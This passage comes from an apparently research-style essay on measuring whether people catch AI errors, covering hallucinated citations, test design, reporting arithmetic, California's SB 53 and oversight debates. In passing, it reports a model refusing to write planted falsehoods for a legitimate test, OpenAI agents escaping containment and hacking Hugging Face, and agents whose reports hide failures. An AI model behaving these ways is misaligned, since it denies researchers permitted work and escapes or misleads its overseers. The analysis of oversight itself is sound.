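Tests of the models don't settle whether invented precedents are becoming rarer in filings. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight successive default models in the free version of ChatGPT. About 25% of citations were false with early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% with a GPT-4o model from 2024, and 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including more obscure ones. These tests predate this year's models, so Charlotin could be right about the recent decline. But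 the count may also be falling because errors have become subtler and people no longer notice them.

Chat logs are hard to compare over time. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) tracks WildChat users by IP address, an unreliable way to tell whether two conversations come from the same person. It uses only conversations from before September 2024 because later activity had huge spikes that did not look like ordinary chatting. If Anthropic repeated its count and found less fact-checking, the cause could be more careless users, fewer errors by Claude, or new users with different tasks.

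The audit of scientific references provides the best evidence of a trend, because Zhao and colleagues applied one method to every year and had a baseline from before language models. The rate of invented references rose, most steeply from mid-2024. But the audit can't show whether scientists check less than they used to, because they were also using AI more. To find out, researchers would need the references an AI originally suggested, so they could count how many of the false ones scientists removed.

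## What a valid measure of error-catching would need

Chat logs and court records leave out the errors that nobody noticed. A test avoids this gap because its designers choose the errors, but it has other problems. Suppose our office worker catches five of eight wrong statements in a test. An employer who concludes that the worker is good at catching AI errors assumes that the worker found the five without help from a chatbot in another browser tab, that eight different errors would have given a similar result, that the worker is as careful on an ordinary afternoon, and that the result is precise enough to act on.

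Test designers call these steps scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. A score is valid for a particular use if there is evidence for every step the use depends on, so the same test can be valid for comparing countries and invalid for choosing staff. Peh and colleagues go through the four steps for their own test of AI use and concede that only the scoring and the level of the pass mark have any support so far, and that this support comes from simulated candidates.

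### Is there one skill to measure?

To find out whether error-catching is a general skill or mostly subject knowledge, researchers would have to test the same people in several subjects and measure how much they know about each. If it is a general skill, then among people with similar knowledge of law and medicine, those who catch more legal errors should also tend to catch more medical ones. This correlation should be weaker if error-catching is mostly subject knowledge.

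| Correlation | If checking is a general skill | If it is mostly subject knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in law with sensitivity in medicine | High | No higher than shared knowledge would explain |
| Sensitivity in law with knowledge of law | Modest | High |
| Sensitivity in law with sensitivity in medicine, among people who know equally much about both | Still clearly positive | Near zero |

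The last row matters most. Educated people tend to know more about both subjects, so some correlation would appear even without a general error-catching skill. The researchers would have to compare sensitivity (d′) rather than catch rates. They would also need to measure intelligence and patience, because what looks like a separate skill might only be those traits.

Existing studies contain only some of these parts. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed how 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics or moral reasoning, first alone and then with a language model. A statistical model that gave each person separate abilities for working alone and working with AI fitted the answers better than a model with one ability. The highest correlation between the two abilities was 0.64, and solo ability left at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI unexplained.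 People who did well with the AI on questions it could solve by itself also tended to do well on questions it couldn't (correlation 0.80), so something besides subject knowledge seems to help. But each participant answered questions from only one subject, so the study can't show whether this ability carries over to another. The ability also includes skill at asking questions, which a person can have without catching errors.

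People can miss an error even when they have the knowledge to catch it. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* recounts the original experiments on this illusion, in which participants gave such answers to 52.3% of the distorted questions, even though the researchers had told them that some questions might be distorted. The figure fell to 26.5% in a later experiment, in which participants judged statements as true or false and the wrong name came at the beginning. The drop shows how much depends on the wording, which would make any lasting difference between people harder to find.

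Studies suggest that the ability to judge one's own answers carries over modestly from one task to another. *Metacognitive Ability and the Precision of Confidence* measured how closely people's confidence tracked whether they were right, and found a correlation of 0.40 between a general-knowledge task and a recognition task. In *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population*, this sensitivity correlated at 0.26 across tasks, and overall confidence at 0.52. Random error lowers these correlations. If each task had a reliability of 0.6, the 0.26 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.43. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, add that small samples and differences between tasks can hide a shared ability. But none of these tasks involved judging an AI's answers.

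Research on lie detection is less encouraging. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) describes a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo of 12,704 people who judged whether speakers were lying. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, people's accuracy scored 0.13, their readiness to believe speakers 0.43, and how easy a speaker was to see through 0.67. People differed more reliably in trust than in skill, and the outcome depended more on the liar than on the judge. Law and colleagues found no reliable differences in skill in two studies of their own. But people detect lies at about chance level. Nobody can stand out at a task with so few usable clues, whereas people can look up an invented precedent.

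The evidence fits a modest general skill, perhaps a habit of noticing and looking things up, plus a larger skill specific to each subject. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* (Maertens, Götz and colleagues, 2023) presents a validated test of how well people tell true news from false, but AI errors cover far more subjects than news does. A survey of error-catching should therefore report a score for each subject. A single national figure would depend on how much weight its designers gave to drug doses, contract clauses and recipes.

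Peh and colleagues avoid the problem by supplying every fact a candidate needs, so that their tasks don't measure job knowledge. This makes candidates from different professions easier to compare, but the tasks only measure how well people check against a supplied source. A person who reads a chatbot's answer at home often has no source beside it and has to rely on what they already know to suspect an error.

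### When an AI can pass the test by itself

A score also stops measuring a skill if people can pass without it. Item-response theory, the usual mathematics of test design, treats the chance that a person can do an item as

F(θ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates stronger people from weaker ones. Peh and colleagues assume that people who can't do an item fall back on the best effortless strategy, such as pasting the task into a chatbot and sending back the reply. If that strategy works with probability c, the chance of passing becomes

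P(θ) = c + (1 − c)F(θ)

They call c the AI floor. (It is unrelated to the criterion in signal detection theory, which is also written c.) Test designers already use the same formula to account for guessing on multiple-choice questions. A guesser's chance of being right depends on the number of options, whereas the AI floor can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

If one person can do an item 20% of the time and another can do it 80% of the time, a floor of 0.5 raises their pass rates to 60% and 90%, shrinking the gap between them from 60 points to 30. Each pass is also weaker evidence of ability, because it may have come from the chatbot. An item keeps only 1 − c/P(θ) of its information, meaning its contribution to a precise estimate of ability. When a person's ability equals the item's difficulty, F is 0.5 and P is 0.75 with the same floor, so one third of the information is left. The designers then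 need three items to get as much information as one would give without the floor. For the weaker person in the example, only a sixth is left, so the designers need six.

| AI floor | Information left at the item's own difficulty | Items needed to match 20 without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 |
| 0.10 | 82% | 25 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 34 |
| 0.50 | 33% | 60 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 180 |

Designers can estimate the floor before anyone takes the test by having the model attempt each item many times. A few failures are weak evidence of a low floor, because a model that passes one time in ten will still fail five times in a row 59% of the time. The chance that such a model fails all n attempts is 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 29 attempts (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Designers therefore need 29 straight failures to show with 95% confidence that the floor is below 0.10. Peh and colleagues currently make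 five attempts per item, and five failures show only that the floor is below 0.45 at the same confidence level.

They also found that copying the AI's reply may not be the best strategy for a candidate who makes no effort. Ten of their 16 questions defeated that strategy, but only three of the ten held up in every condition against the strongest effortless strategies, such as pasting the task in pieces or relaying each new message. Small changes to a question also mattered. On one item, the model made a telltale mistake in nine out of ten attempts, but in only four after the designers added six facts that made no difference to the human part of the task.

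An item that relies on a mistake today's chatbot makes will therefore stop working if the next chatbot doesn't make it. Peh and colleagues treat a change of model as a new version of the test and re-estimate every floor. Items last longer if the necessary information arrives only after the person has consulted the AI, or if the person has to answer questions with the AI switched off.

The most natural test of error-catching gives people a draft with mistakes and the source to check it against, but this test is especially easy to pass by using a chatbot. In the trials by Peh and colleagues, the model corrected every mistake in such drafts in all 15 attempts. People completing a survey online at home could therefore score close to 1 on errors of this kind without any skill at checking. The survey's designers would also have to decide whether asking a second chatbot counts as cheating. Forbidding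 it would exclude a sensible way that people check answers in everyday life, but allowing it would make scores rise whenever chatbots improve, even if nobody had become a better checker. Interviewers could instead bring their own devices and run the test with and without an AI.

Rejecting everything is another effortless strategy, so people should pass only if they find the error and leave the correct material alone. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, 1,276 people judged whether images, audio and video were authentic. They recognised 38.8% of the items with AI-generated content but also called 35.4% of the authentic items fake. This gives a d′ of about 0.09, where 0 means no ability to tell the two apart. Testing people on correct items can also reveal skill that testing them on errors misses. In *Don't overthink it*, high-performing experts in business process models found no more errors than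 weaker experts did, but were better at recognising when a model had none.

Long answers need a finer score than accept or reject, because people can accept some claims and reject others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest planting errors, plotting how often people rely on claims against how often the claims are correct, and recording whether people check. Designers may have to plant the errors with ordinary software instead of asking the model to make them. When Peh and colleagues told their model to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials, it refused in all five attempts and sometimes explained why, which revealed the plan.

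### From one set of errors to another

Companies face the problem of choosing errors when they run simulated phishing tests, sending staff fake fraudulent emails and counting who clicks. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten such emails to over 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation across eight months. Some emails fooled 1–2% of recipients and others more than 30%. Dameff (2025), one of the researchers, wrote in the slides *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* that "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" Training lowered the average failure rate by only about two percentage points, so a manager who compared a month of easily spotted emails with a month of harder ones would learn almost nothing about the training.

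AI errors differ just as much, as the silent defects in the programming experiment showed. Designers could rate in advance how hard each error is to catch. *The Phish Scale*, from the American standards agency NIST, describes a method for rating fake emails by their visible warning signs and by how well the story suits the recipients. A similar scale for AI errors might rate how plausible a false claim is and how easily a reader could look it up, though its designers would still have to test it on people.

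Even a large set of errors may not represent the ones people meet. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people who received an AI's advice had outperformed both the AI and people working alone. When they treated the questions as a sample from a larger pool, this advantage held for two tasks but not for a third, which used law school admission test questions. The similarity between test items also matters. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, a study of 17 phishing simulations at an American university, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) found that people who had clicked once were more likely to click again if the next email used similar persuasion cues. A score based on invented precedents may therefore be better at predicting how someone handles other invented precedents than how they handle bad medical advice.

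An item can also be harder for some groups than for others with the same ability. Norwegians may miss a false claim about American tenancy law because they don't know that law, while an awkward translation can make a false sentence easier to spot. The usual check compares people from two groups who have the same total score. If one group does worse on an item, the designers revise or drop it. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) similarly looked for groups in which each survey question on trust in scientists worked differently. But matching people on total score can't reveal a bias that affects every item equally, such as clumsy translation throughout.

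Some differences between groups are real. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, older people did worse than younger ones, and people did slightly better with recordings in a language they spoke (54.5% against 51.3%). If a measure's designers removed every item on which older people did worse, they would also remove the evidence that older people need more protection.

### From the test to an ordinary afternoon

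To find out whether people notice errors unprompted, test designers have to plant an error in some other task without telling participants. This works best once per person, because people who spot one planted error start looking for others. One response from each of a few thousand people is enough to describe a population, but a single response is useless for judging a job applicant. The designers would also have to tell participants about the error afterwards, especially if it concerned something like a drug dose.

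Realistic error rates cause a similar conflict. If 3% of answers are wrong, a person has to judge about 267 answers to see eight errors. People in the experiment by Irons and colleagues took 46 seconds per answer when they had the full article, and at that pace 267 answers would take more than three hours. A survey can spread the work by showing each person a few answers and planting an error for only some people. Raising the error rate instead would make people more watchful and could change who does best. Suppose one person accepts every answer, and another makes the right call 80% of the time whether the AI is right or wrong. The first person scores higher if the AI is right 90% of the time, but lower if it is right 60% of the time. In the experiment that Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed, people differed nearly as much in how far they deferred to the AI as in how good their judgement was,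 so such changes in ranking could be common.

People at home can search the web, but *As Good as a Coin Toss* prevented this to isolate what people could see and hear. A test of everyday checking should allow it, but a real search engine may display an AI's answer above the results, which brings the AI floor back. A simulated web like the one planned for PISA 2029 avoids this, but nobody would already know or trust its sites. Stakes matter too, since small payments made some difference in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. A few cents can't reproduce the fear of sending a client bad legal advice, so test designers might do better to plant harmless errors in people's real work.

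Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage while security officers work. The officers get feedback, and at many airports those who catch too few of the inserted threats have to retrain. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers to rate 600 of these images. They judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers who learn to spot such flaws will score well even if they are not good at finding real weapons.

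At that airport, officers caught 88% of the inserted threats. Even if they caught every flawed image, they must have caught about 82% of the others, so the flaws weaken this score without making it worthless. But we can't use the 88% to estimate what an untrained public would catch. Officers know that their job is to find threats and that some will be fake, and the inserted images make threats far more common than they would otherwise be. The score also counts only catches, not false alarms, although an officer who stopped every bag would soon hold up the queue.

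Simulated phishing is closer to everyday AI use because it reaches people while they are thinking about something else. It also shows how little one result reveals about a person. In the trial by Ho and colleagues, a typical email fooled about 10% of recipients, yet more than 56% of employees clicked at least once during the study. If everyone had the same 10% chance of clicking in each of eight months, 57% would click at least once. People do differ in how likely they are to click, but a single click doesn't predict the next one well. Hydari and colleagues found that 20% of those who had clicked on one email clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't, and they attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between people.

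### How many people, and how many errors

Suppose a government wants to know whether the public's catch rate has fallen from 37% to 32% between two surveys. Nobody knows the public's real rate, but 37% matches the rate for the unaided committees in Shi and colleagues. Each participant has one planted error to catch. The usual standards are a 5% risk of reporting a change that didn't happen, which gives the 1.96 below, and an 80% chance of detecting one that did, which gives the 0.84.

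people per survey = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.37 × 0.63 + 0.32 × 0.68) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,400

Interviewers who visit homes usually question several people in each neighbourhood, and neighbours tend to resemble one another. With ten people per neighbourhood and a correlation of 0.05 between neighbours' results, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 2,050 people. If the designers plant an error for only one participant in three to keep the error rate realistic, they need three times as many people.

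The survey must also include correct answers to show that sensitivity had fallen, and not just people's readiness to object. If people wrongly rejected 24% of correct answers both times, and each participant judged one correct and one wrong answer, each survey would need about 3,000 people to detect the same fall as a drop in d′. With ten correct answers per person, it would need about 1,600, or somewhat more if each person's judgements resemble one another. Adding correct answers is an easy way to gain precision because they don't reveal to participants that they are being tested.

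The choice of errors adds uncertainty that more participants cannot remove. Suppose that catch rates for different errors have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which is plausible given how much they varied in the programming experiment. If each survey used 20 newly chosen errors, the choice of errors alone would give the difference between the two surveys a standard error of about eight points, too large to reliably detect a real fall of five points. Detecting such a fall would take about 390 different errors in each survey, even with unlimited participants. The alternative is to use the same errors in both surveys.

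### Weaker people or subtler errors

Using the same errors would also help to explain a fall in the score. In the item-response model, the chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, θ − b, so a lower score alone can't show whether people have become worse at catching errors or the errors have become harder to catch. Research on fake images suggests that errors could become harder to catch. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* describes a study in which people were better at telling real faces from the output of older image generators than from that of newer ones.

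Test designers deal with this by repeating some items, called anchor items, unchanged. A survey could include both anchor errors and errors typical of the models in use at the time.

| Catch rate | First survey | Second survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor errors, identical both times | 40% | 38% | −2 points |
| Errors typical of current models | 40% | 30% | −10 points |

If the anchors stayed equally difficult, people's ability would account for about two of the ten points, and subtler errors for the other eight. But anchors can become easier when people have seen them before. In *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), 396 of 471 participants had already seen at least one question from an older, popular reasoning test. To check whether this had changed what those questions measured, *The Behavioural Reflection Test* compared these participants with the other 75, using a set of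 new questions as the common standard. Researchers could run the same check on a survey of error-catching if they kept most of its errors secret.

Anchors also become outdated, even if they don't leak. A false claim about a tax rate becomes a different item once the rate changes. People may learn to recognise the typical mistakes of 2026 and catch more of them in 2031, without getting any better at catching new ones. Or they may forget those mistakes because assistants no longer make them, and seem less skilled when they are only out of practice at spotting obsolete errors. An anchor that involves a live assistant changes with every new model, so the assistant's text has to be recorded.

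Survey designers can replace a few anchor errors each time and repeat the rest from the previous survey. This keeps the errors up to date, but each step from one survey to the next adds some uncertainty to long-term comparisons, and after several surveys the latest survey shares no errors with the first. Anchors can show whether people have become worse at catching one kind of error, but not how people from the first survey would have handled errors that did not yet exist.

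### What a score could be used for

A short test gives only a rough estimate of one person's catch rate. The office worker who caught five of eight errors has a measured rate of 62.5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 91%. Narrowing the margin to ten percentage points either way would take about 96 errors. If 30% of the answers were wrong, the worker would have to check 320 answers, which would take about four hours. Even then, the score would only show how well people catch errors when they know there are errors to find. Employers who want to use such a score would also need evidence that people with high scores catch more errors at work. Peh and colleagues list a comparison of scores with supervisors' judgements among the studies they have yet to do.

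Airport security officers who miss too many inserted threats must retrain and then pass a separate test of reading X-ray images before they return to work. A firm could likewise treat a low score as a reason to look more closely at how someone works with an assistant, rather than as proof that they are careless.

A score for a country needs less data from each person and could be trusted sooner, if it made a narrow claim. It could state what share of a described set of errors adults caught, and how many right answers they rejected, under conditions the survey agency had published. A regulator who wants to know how many of a product's errors get past its users needs a test built from current errors. For that purpose, a fall in the score is bad news whether people have become worse at catching errors or the errors have become subtler. The cause does matter to an education minister who wants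 to know whether schools are doing their job, so the minister needs the anchors.

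## How individual catches add up, or fail to add up, to oversight

Even a low catch rate might be enough when many people see the same error, because only one of them has to report it. Suppose each user notices a certain error with probability p, and a user who has noticed it reports it with probability r. If users act independently, the chance that n of them produce at least one report is

1 − (1 − pr)ⁿ

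Nobody has measured p, the share of users who catch an error, or r, the share of those who report it, for everyday AI use. If p were 5% and r were 2%, figures chosen only for illustration, one user in 1,000 would report the error. The chance of at least one report would be 63% with 1,000 users and 99% with 5,000. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the catch rate with AI assistance was about 56% of the unaided rate. If p fell by the same proportion, the chance of at least one report would be 43% with 1,000 users and 94% with 5,000.

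A large audience can therefore make up for inattentive readers, but slowly. With the original values, an average of 999 people see the error before someone reports it, and about 950 of them don't notice it. Because the formula gives p and r equal weight, doubling the share of people who report what they notice would help as much as doubling the catch rate. It is probably also easier to make the report button more convenient than to make the public more careful.

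Whoever receives the reports still has to sort them, because people also object to correct answers. Suppose 3 answers in 100 are wrong, 5,000 people read each answer, and 5% of readers object to a wrong answer while 1% object to a correct one. If readers report 2% of their objections, a wrong answer gets five reports on average and a correct one gets one. A developer who reviewed every answer with at least one report would review all three wrong answers and about 61 correct ones. If the developer reviewed only answers with at least three reports, that would include about eight correct answers and, on average, 2.6 of the three wrong ones.

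### Errors that numbers can't reach

Many chatbot answers go to only one person, so n is 1 and the chance of a report is 0.1%. If a thousand people each received a different wrong answer, they would send about one report in total, covering one of the thousand errors. A model that invents a precedent for our office worker may invent the same one for others, so a developer could catch more errors by grouping similar conversations, but someone would have to look for the pattern.

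If no layperson can recognise the error, p is zero and so is the chance of a report, however many lay users there are. An expert might recognise it, but people seldom ask an assistant about things they already know. If 10 of 1,000 readers were experts who would each notice the error half the time, and nobody else would notice it, the chance of a report would be about 10%.

### When everyone misses the same errors

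The formula is accurate only if readers catch errors independently, but readers share blind spots. Suppose 10% of people would notice each error in one half of all errors, and nobody would notice any in the other half. The average catch rate is still 5%, but 1,000 users would report 43% of errors instead of 63%, and no number of users could report more than 50%. A survey that published only the average would not show this limit.

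Blind spots overlap even more if everyone uses one AI to check another. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) analysed 174,384 AI judgements on questions such as whether evidence supports a claim. When the same model judged an item several times, its errors were almost perfectly correlated (median 1.00), and a majority vote of three runs was barely better than a single run.

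Different models make more varied errors, but their errors still overlap a lot. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested how well people and four AI models recognise synthetic legal evidence, using 999 images. Whether one model was right about an image correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 with whether another was. Between people and any one model, the correlation was only 0.26 to 0.34. Shi and colleagues' results also showed more overlap between two models than between people and a model.

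If everyone checked their answers with the same AI, which caught 80% of errors and always missed the same 20%, each user would be far better protected than a reader who catches 5%. But users together could never report more than 80% of errors, whereas unaided readers would pass that level at about 1,600 users if their misses were independent. Real readers' misses aren't independent, so they would need more users to pass 80%, or might never pass it. Still, if people relied on the AI and stopped looking for errors themselves, nobody would find the other 20%.

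### Leaving it to someone else

The reporting rate may fall as the audience grows. Someone who has spotted an error has already avoided its harm, so they gain little by reporting it. Even people who would benefit from a correction may wait for somebody else to ask for it.

Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose n users have all noticed an error. Each values its correction at b, and making a report costs c, which is less than b. If everyone follows the same strategy, they settle at a reporting rate where reporting and waiting are equally worthwhile, which gives

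chance that nobody reports = (c ÷ b)^(n ÷ (n − 1))

If the trouble of reporting is a fifth of what the correction is worth to each user, the chance that nobody reports is 4% with two users, 17% with ten and almost 20% with 1,000. More users therefore make a report less likely, the reverse of what happened when r was fixed. If the correction is worth less to each user than the trouble of reporting, nobody reports.

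People aren't this calculating, and some will report an error out of goodwill or annoyance. The nearest evidence is research on automation cited in an appendix to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026). That research found that operators were especially prone to accept a system's errors when they had little individual accountability. A chatbot user has no accountability for what the assistant tells the next person. But the research was on operators, and low accountability isn't quite the same as expecting others to check, so the size of the effect among the public is unknown.

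### Where a report goes

The easiest way to report an error is usually a feedback button under the answer. Developers commonly train models on human feedback. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn that approval from tired or inattentive users could teach a system to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. They have not measured this risk, but arithmetic shows how it could happen. If 5% of readers notice an error and everyone is equally likely to press a button, the wrong answer gets 19 approvals for every complaint. People who notice an error are probably more likely to respond, but they would have to be 19 times as likely for complaints to match approvals.

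Incident databases collect reports where outsiders can see them. One example is Charlotin's list of court cases, which depends partly on referrals. Publishing such a list can warn lawyers and embarrass developers, but the person who maintains it cannot make anyone fix a model.

A legal route could add that power. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, created one of the first for the general public. The state's Office of Emergency Services runs a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report a "critical safety incident", as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explains. According to the Act's text in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the term covers:

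- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its developer that materially increases catastrophic risk
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident

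An office worker misled about a contract clause has nothing to report under this definition. A patient injured by a wrong drug dose probably doesn't either, because a false answer is not a loss of control. CalMatters (2025) reports that critics complain the law's idea of catastrophic risk also leaves out disinformation and discrimination. Developers must also publish a way for people to contact them, but that provision doesn't require them to act on what they hear.

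Under the section on incident reports, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the office "shall" review reports from developers but "may" review reports from the public. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law. The office must produce an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, so unreviewed reports from the public would not appear in it.

The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's register entry, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The portal's page gives no figures, so as of early December 2026 there is no official count of the reports the public has sent, and no way to tell whether any of them led to a correction. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incident information.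 They add that the Act has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so its weaknesses could spread too.

The law's first prominent test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves, escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

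California's attorney general investigated and sued OpenAI in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Two days later, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. An attack on another company is far more conspicuous than a false sentence in one person's chat, yet this one fell outside the reporting rules, and the state acted through its attorney general instead.

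### Will people keep noticing?

The calculations above hold p fixed, but it could drift over the years as people rely on AI. If p halved, an error would have to reach twice as many people to have the same chance of being reported. Nobody has followed people long enough to measure such a drift, but two recent models describe how it might happen.

Jolakoski and colleagues model two human abilities that support each other, reasoning about new problems and accumulated knowledge. They assume that AI capability changes much faster than either ability and can strengthen or weaken the links between them. Each coefficient in their equations shifts according to

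coefficient with AI = coefficient without AI + ω × R⁴ ÷ (R⁴ + 1)

where R is machine capability relative to human ability, and ω is the largest effect AI could have, good or bad. The effect stays small until machines come close to people. At the benchmark value the researchers used, R is 0.54 and AI has 8% of its full effect. If R reached 1, it would have half.

The results depend on which effects the researchers assume. In one set of scenarios, AI makes reasoning ability fade faster, by a proportion h at full effect, but also makes reasoning contribute more to knowledge, by a proportion g. Reasoning and knowledge both decline if g is smaller than h, and both improve if g is more than 1.89 times h. In between, people know more but reason less well. With h at 0.5, the long-run changes on a scale like that of IQ tests are as follows.

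| Boost to knowledge-building, g | Reasoning | Knowledge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −5.8 | −4.1 | Decline |
| 0.70 | −2.1 | +3.4 | Mixed |
| 1.20 | +2.3 | +12.2 | Improvement |

Other assumptions produce a tipping point. If AI weakens reasoning's contribution to knowledge enough, the two abilities no longer settle at a stable level. People recover from setbacks more and more slowly as that point approaches. Still other settings produce cycles of about 31 years.

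None of these outcomes is a forecast. Jolakoski and colleagues chose a range of values for ω because they know of no multi-year record to estimate it from, and their model represents one average person with no random variation. Since the model can produce decline, improvement or cycles, almost any trend would fit some version of it. It also describes general abilities, so even a well-tested version could not by itself predict how many AI errors people catch.

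Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, offers a narrower model that researchers could test more directly. It describes people who practise judging whether evidence supports a claim, with an AI's verdict in view, and then read a correct explanation from another source. Trattner assumes that people check the evidence less when they think the AI is reliable, that they learn mainly from their own checks, and that a check teaches the same amount whatever prompted it. What people think of the AI follows

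perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + verdicts seen to be right) ÷ (κ + verdicts seen)

where κ is the number of verdicts that the initial statement is worth to them. Someone with a κ of 10 who hears that an assistant is right 80% of the time would rate it at 94% after seeing it get 24 verdicts right in a row.

Trattner simulated 24 practice claims spread over three weekly sessions, followed by a test without AI 90 days later. The gains in the table are medians across 1,000 sets of assumed values.

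| Practice with | Claims people checked | Gain in later accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant that is always right, and said to be | 16% | Baseline |
| An assistant said to make errors, but which makes none | 40% | 2.4 points |
| An assistant that makes errors at the stated rate | 57% | 3.6 points |
| An always-right assistant, but a task that requires checking | 100% | 5.8 points |

The model's boldest prediction is that hearing about errors improves people's later judgement even if they never encounter one. The model also predicts that this benefit disappears when the task already forces people to check, and that extra effort without checking teaches them nothing. Trattner collected no data, so these predictions are untested. A rival explanation, in which doubt also makes each check more thorough, would be hard to rule out. In the simulations, this added thoroughness typically made a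 difference of about half a point when everyone had to check, and excluding even a two-point difference would take about 530 people per group.

Trattner's theory doesn't cover everyday oversight, because people outside a course rarely get a correct explanation after each answer. He does infer that a general notice that an assistant can make mistakes gives no error rate, so any effect should be small and fade as users see the assistant succeed. If so, the small notice under the office worker's answer would stop working just as the worker comes to depend on the assistant.

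### How much to ask of the public

Xie and Cullen argue that taking part in oversight deepens people's discernment, which makes them better at oversight. Mitchell and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Trattner's model suggests how both could be right. People would improve if they examined evidence and then learned the answer, but they would get little practice from approving one output after another, which looks more like everyday use.

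One reason to rely on the public is that often nobody else is checking. No regulator reads the office worker's chat, and the developer's checks have already missed the error. People can also catch some errors that an automated check would miss. Xie and Cullen go further and argue that education would reduce dependence on outside auditing. The reporting model gives little support to this claim, because a better-educated public still needs someone to receive its reports and correct the system.

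Critics object that this makes users responsible for problems that developers created. Mitchell and colleagues write that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, and that companies tell them to double-check outputs without giving them adequate means to do so. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity that "does not arise incidentally". They say it requires people with an assigned role, suitable training and the power to intervene. They warn of an illusion of control when people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means.

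By that definition, the office worker who corrects an email isn't overseeing the assistant. Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting single outputs from retraining or redesigning a system and from enforcing rules, and a user can do only the first. Their framework is for high-risk uses, such as reading brain scans, so it doesn't show that public catches are worthless elsewhere. But it does give regulators a reason not to count users as a safeguard unless their reports reach someone who can change the system. California's new recommendations put the main duties on companies and the state. Neither group of critics shows that developers have tested their products less because they expect users to find the errors, though developers would have an incentive to do so.

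Agents make errors even harder for the public to catch. An agent may produce plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can read them, or delete a file before its user has seen anything wrong. Its final report can also hide a failure. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users grant one permission after another without paying much attention. The chance that a user catches such errors, p, may be close to zero, however skilled the user is.

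Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise as they happen. The second is that better logs and explanations will solve the problem. They reply that users rarely read these closely, and that explanations can lead users to trust a system more than they should. The third is that better-aligned AI will need no oversight. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on the preferences of worn-out users could reward outputs that discourage scrutiny.

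The argument that agents are hard to inspect is more convincing than the claim that overseeing them wears people down. That second claim rests largely on short studies, users' own accounts and research on other kinds of automation. Most of the proposed remedies also suit workplaces better than homes. An employer can ask staff to record their own view before they see the agent's, plant known errors in its output, and give a break or retraining to those who miss them. No one is in a position to give the general public such breaks. Some evidence also suggests that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

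AI checkers avoid many of these difficulties because they don't get tired, can read everything an agent produces, and can run before the user sees an answer. *NewsBench* (2026) compared an AI judge with experts who verified claims in AI news reporting. The judge agreed only moderately with the experts (an F1 score of 0.69, where 1 is perfect), but the experts also agreed only moderately with one another (0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). A fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true, and found that in 60% of them the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous.

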